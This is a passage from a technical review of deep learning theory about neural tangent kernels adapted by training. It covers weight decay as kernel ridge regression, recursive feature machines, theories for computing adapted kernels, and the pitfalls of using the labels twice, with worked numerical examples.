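The argument requires fully whitened inputs. As predicted, regression with the final NTK described the outputs of two-layer ReLU networks well when they were trained on 1,000 whitened images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. With unwhitened inputs, the kernel must keep changing direction while the loss falls, and the outputs deviated from the final-kernel prediction. Silent alignment can therefore explain only part of the agreement on ordinary images.

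Weight decay gives a more general reason. Suppose training minimises half the sum of squared errors plus (δ/2)|θ|², and that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᵐ. A ReLU network with m layers and no bias terms has this property. Where training comes to rest, the gradient is zero, so

δθ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))∇f(xᵢ).

Now take the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x). The left side becomes mδf(x), because θ · ∇f(x) = m f(x) for such a network, and the right side becomes Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)). Solving for f gives

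f(x) = k(x)(K + mδI)⁻¹y,

where K is the NTK at the final weights. The trained network is exactly kernel ridge regression with its own final kernel. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derived this result for very wide networks and tested it on a two-layer network of 5,000 neurons trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images. The formula matched the network's predictions when they used weight decay and failed when they did not.

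### What weight decay penalises

Outside the lazy regime, weight decay helps to choose the kernel, in addition to penalising the kernel norm as the formula above suggests.

The difference appears even in a model with four weights, f(x) = ab x₁ + cd x₂. The weights start at a = c = 1 and b = d = 0, and the model is trained on the single example x = (2, 1) with label 1. The table lists the coefficients each method gives to x₁ and x₂.

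| Method | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with the initial NTK | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Gradient descent with small steps, no weight decay | 0.405 | 0.189 |
| Regression with the final NTK of that run | 0.414 | 0.172 |
| Gradient descent with very weak weight decay, run to the end | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Regression with the final NTK of that run | 0.500 | 0.000 |

All five functions fit the label. For a given product ab, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|ab|, so weight decay here penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours using only the stronger input. The kernel norm would instead penalise the sum of their squares. Weakening the decay only makes training take longer to reach the last solution.

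Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, proved that this is a general problem. Outside the lazy regime, both ordinary weight decay and a penalty on distance from the starting weights change which solution training selects, and the change does not vanish as the penalty goes to zero. They argue that this particularly harms pretrained networks, whose starting weights contain useful information. They instead propose penalising the squared length of the path the weights travel, which amounts to early stopping under exact gradient flow.

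### Recursive feature machines

A kernel can also be adapted without a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the recursive feature machine, which does this, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). Its kernel depends on the distance between inputs, but squared distance is measured as (x − x') · M(x − x'), where the matrix M starts as the identity. The method repeats four steps.

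1. Fit kernel ridge regression with the current M.
2. Calculate the gradient of the fitted function with respect to the input, ∇f(xᵢ), at each training point.
3. Average the outer products of these gradients to get a new matrix, M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Return to step 1 with the new M.

Each diagonal entry of M is the mean squared slope of the fitted function along one input. Inputs that barely affect the prediction get small entries, so the next kernel treats points that differ only in those inputs as nearly identical.

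In a simple example, two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the label is −1 if the first input is 0 and +1 if it is 1, so the second input is irrelevant. The training points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test point is (1, 1), whose true label is +1. The kernel is 2 to the power of minus the squared distance, there is no ridge, and M is rescaled after each round so that its diagonal entries sum to 2.

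| Fit | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Off-diagonal entry | Prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 0.07 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.03 | −0.22 | 0.84 |

In the first fit, the test point is equally close to an example labelled +1 and one labelled −1, and the prediction is only 0.25. But the slopes of that fit are steeper along the first input than along the second, and their mean squares are in a ratio of nine to one. The second fit uses this ratio as its weights, and the prediction rises to 0.71. The prediction stays below 1 mainly because of the off-diagonal entry. Three examples do not determine the relevant direction exactly, so the kernel measures distance along a line tilted about six degrees from the first input.

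The method depends on the first fit capturing some of the target. If the initial kernel has recovered almost none of it, the slopes mostly reflect leakage from other modes, and reweighting by them may not help.

The link to neural networks is an observed regularity called the neural feature ansatz. In a trained network, the matrix WᵀW formed from a layer's weights is roughly proportional to a power of the averaged outer product of the gradients with respect to that layer's inputs. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws on which a theory of deep learning could build. Part of it can be derived for the first step of training. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, studied a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on one direction u and has a linear part. After one large gradient step, the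 last-layer kernel is close to

K₁(x, x') = K₀(Γ^(1/2)x, Γ^(1/2)x'), with Γ = A I + B uuᵀ,

where K₀ is the initial kernel and the numbers A and B depend on the step size and the amount of data. This is the same kind of reweighting as in a recursive feature machine, with inputs stretched along the direction that matters. It raises the eigenvalues of modes aligned with u. With ReLU neurons it also changes the eigenmodes themselves, by mixing the strongest one with a quadratic function of u · x.

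Recursive feature machines have performed best on benchmarks of tabular data. In *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) treat them as the state of the art on a standard collection of UCI classification datasets. Lauditi and colleagues cite work in which the method reproduces grokking, a sudden improvement in test accuracy long after a model has fitted its training data.

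### Calculating the adapted kernel from theory

An after kernel has to be computed from a trained network. A theory that could calculate the kernel without training would be more useful, and Lauditi and colleagues developed two such theories for infinitely wide networks scaled so that their features keep changing. The parameter γ sets the strength of feature learning, and γ = 0 recovers the lazy regime.

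The first theory adds random noise to the weight updates, so that after long training the weights are a sample from a Bayesian posterior. Each hidden layer has two unknown n × n matrices, a kernel and an auxiliary matrix. The solution minimises a function over the kernels while maximising it over the auxiliary matrices. In a nonlinear network, evaluating that function requires averages over the activations, and because the activations are no longer Gaussian, these averages have to be estimated by sampling.

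The second theory describes training with weight decay and no noise, and its kernel is the adapted NTK. Computing this kernel requires simulating the activations and gradients of typical neurons over all of training, because their values at each moment depend on all earlier ones. The kernels are averages over these neurons but also determine how the neurons change, so one repeats the simulation until the kernels it produces match the ones it used. Weight decay makes the influence of the random initial weights shrink exponentially, which allows the kernel to settle.

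Deep linear networks are much simpler. With whitened inputs and no noise, each kernel grows only in the direction of the labels. Write c_ℓ for the overlap of the kernel in layer ℓ with the labels, scaled to start at 1. For L layers, the theory gives

c_ℓ = (1 + γ²/c_L)^ℓ.

With eight layers and γ = 1, the overlap is 1.21 in the first layer and 4.69 in the last. Simulations of finite networks matched this exponential growth across layers. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) had already found that changing only the output scale strengthens adaptation in every layer.

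For nonlinear networks, Lauditi and colleagues checked test loss, the kernel matrices and the distribution of activations. For two-layer networks of 5,000 neurons trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, both theories closely predicted test loss at various sample sizes. The adapted kernels had lower loss than the lazy ones, except in a narrow range of small sample sizes where feature learning led to overfitting. The evidence for deep networks is weaker. For a five-layer network, the researchers started the solver from the trained network's own kernels with some noise added. The solver returned to those kernels, which confirms that they satisfy the equations but doesn't show that one could find them without training the network.

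*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) replaces training with an explicit procedure. It builds one kernel per layer, each from the simple features of the previous layer that correlate most with the label. The procedure avoids simulating gradient descent, but it assumes that networks select features in a similar way.

### When a changed kernel changes little

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes theories in which training only rescales the kernel from those in which the kernel adapts to the task. The distinction matters because a kernel can become more aligned with the labels while its predictions barely change.

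Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, found an example that they could solve exactly. After one gradient step in an infinitely wide linear network, the kernel matrix of each layer changes from K to K + τ(Ky)(Ky)ᵀ. The strength τ grows with the square of the step size and roughly the cube of the layer's depth. The added term points towards the labels, as feature learning should. Yet regression with the new kernel gives the old predictor multiplied by a constant,

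1 + δτq/(1 + τp),

where q = Ky · (K + δI)⁻¹y and p = Ky · (K + δI)⁻¹Ky. Without a ridge the constant is 1, and the new kernel changes nothing.

In the two-point example with δ = 0.5, q is 0.625 and p is 0.6875. Every prediction grows by 19% with τ = 1, and by at most 45% for any τ. The prediction at the test point therefore rises from 0.525 to 0.62 with τ = 1, and to at most 0.76 for any τ, which is below the ridgeless value of 0.867. The step partly undoes the shrinkage caused by the ridge, but it also amplifies fitted noise by the same factor.

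Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that adapting the kernel with one training step in a linear network never beats the original kernel with a well-chosen ridge if the inputs vary equally in all directions. The gains that Ba and colleagues found for such inputs therefore need nonlinear neurons, whose kernels change in more ways. In a linear network, the step can help if the inputs vary much more along one direction and the target is aligned with it. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved an advantage with one example per five input dimensions and 11 times the usual variance in that direction, when the squared alignment is between 0.13 and 0.48 times the noise variance.

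### Training a kernel to lower its estimated risk

If ordinary training improves the NTK as a side effect, improving it directly might work better. Schwab and colleagues use the network only to define an NTK, ignoring its output. They adjust the network's weights by gradient descent to minimise GCV, the estimate of test error from the training data, and then use kernel ridge regression with the resulting NTK.

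The first test of the directly trained NTK used a noisy, oscillating function of one direction in ten-dimensional space, with 1,000 examples and a single hidden layer of 64 neurons. Averaged over ten runs, the directly trained NTK had the lowest test error, followed by the after kernel of an ordinary network and then the network itself. The directly trained kernel also did best on MNIST and on Higgs, a particle physics dataset, when each method used its best ridge. On the UCI datasets it matched recursive feature machines. The networks and most of the datasets were small, so the results do not show that the method would beat large networks on images.

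### Using the labels twice

The main objection to adapted kernels is that they use the labels twice, once to build the kernel and again to fit the function. The derivations of the test-error formula and of GCV both assume that the kernel was chosen without using the labels. If the kernel depends on the labels, these calculations can fail completely.

Suppose 100 training labels yᵢ are random, each ±1, and a function g equals yᵢ at each training input and takes any values elsewhere. The kernel K(x, x') = g(x)g(x') has the training matrix yyᵀ. With δ = 1, GCV estimates a test error of 0.0001, but no method can have a true error below 1 because the labels are random. Minimising GCV over a flexible enough family of kernels could therefore produce pure memorisation. The minimised value of GCV is not sound evidence for the method of Schwab and colleagues, but their low test errors are, because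 they measured them on separate data.

Alignment between kernel and labels is also an unreliable sign of good features. Simon (2022) shows in *On Kernel Regression with Data-Dependent Kernels* that the best kernel one can choose after seeing the labels is the average of f(x)f(x') over all target functions that remain possible given the data, weighted by their probability. Regression with this kernel returns the best possible prediction. Its training matrix is yyᵀ, the same as the memorising kernel's, so one cannot distinguish the best kernel from a worthless one from the training matrix alone. In an experiment with a small convolutional network and 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, Simon found that alignment rose on both training and test images but was higher on the training images.

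One reply is to fit the kernel on fresh data. Vyas and colleagues extracted after kernels from networks trained on n examples and fitted them to n new ones. The test errors were very similar to those from reusing the original examples and to those of the networks themselves, so the after kernel's success in these experiments does not come from memorising particular labels. Since the kernel does not depend on the new examples, the usual theory can apply. Wei and colleagues' accurate GCV predictions for networks pretrained on ImageNet are an example, because the labels that shaped those kernels came from a different dataset. But this approach still requires training the network before predicting anything, and it uses twice as many labels.

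Theories that calculate the kernel avoid the first of these problems. Lobo and colleagues calculate a kernel that depends on the target function, the step size and the amount of data, but not on the particular labels drawn, and they fit the last layer on separate examples. Lauditi and colleagues use the training labels twice, but their equations account for this by describing how the labels shape the kernel and the predictor together. These equations don't give a short formula for test error, so one has to solve them for a given training set and then measure the resulting predictor's error on test images.

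An error bound can also account for the kernel's dependence on the data. In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) bounded how much a trained model's predictions change when one label is redrawn with fresh noise and the model is retrained. With Gaussian noise of variance ε², the average squared change at the training inputs is at most 4ε²D/n, where D is the expected effective dimension of the trained model. For a linear model, D is the sum of squared learnabilities, calculated from the training data. For a network, they calculate D from the gradients after training and add a correction for the model's curvature, which captures how the features respond to the labels. If D is 50 with 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the bound is 0.2.

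The bound also limits the gap between training error and the error on new labels at the same inputs, but extending it to new inputs requires further assumptions. It requires the solution to be a well-defined minimum, for example because of weight decay, and to move smoothly as the labels change. Like the after kernel, the effective dimension is known only after training.
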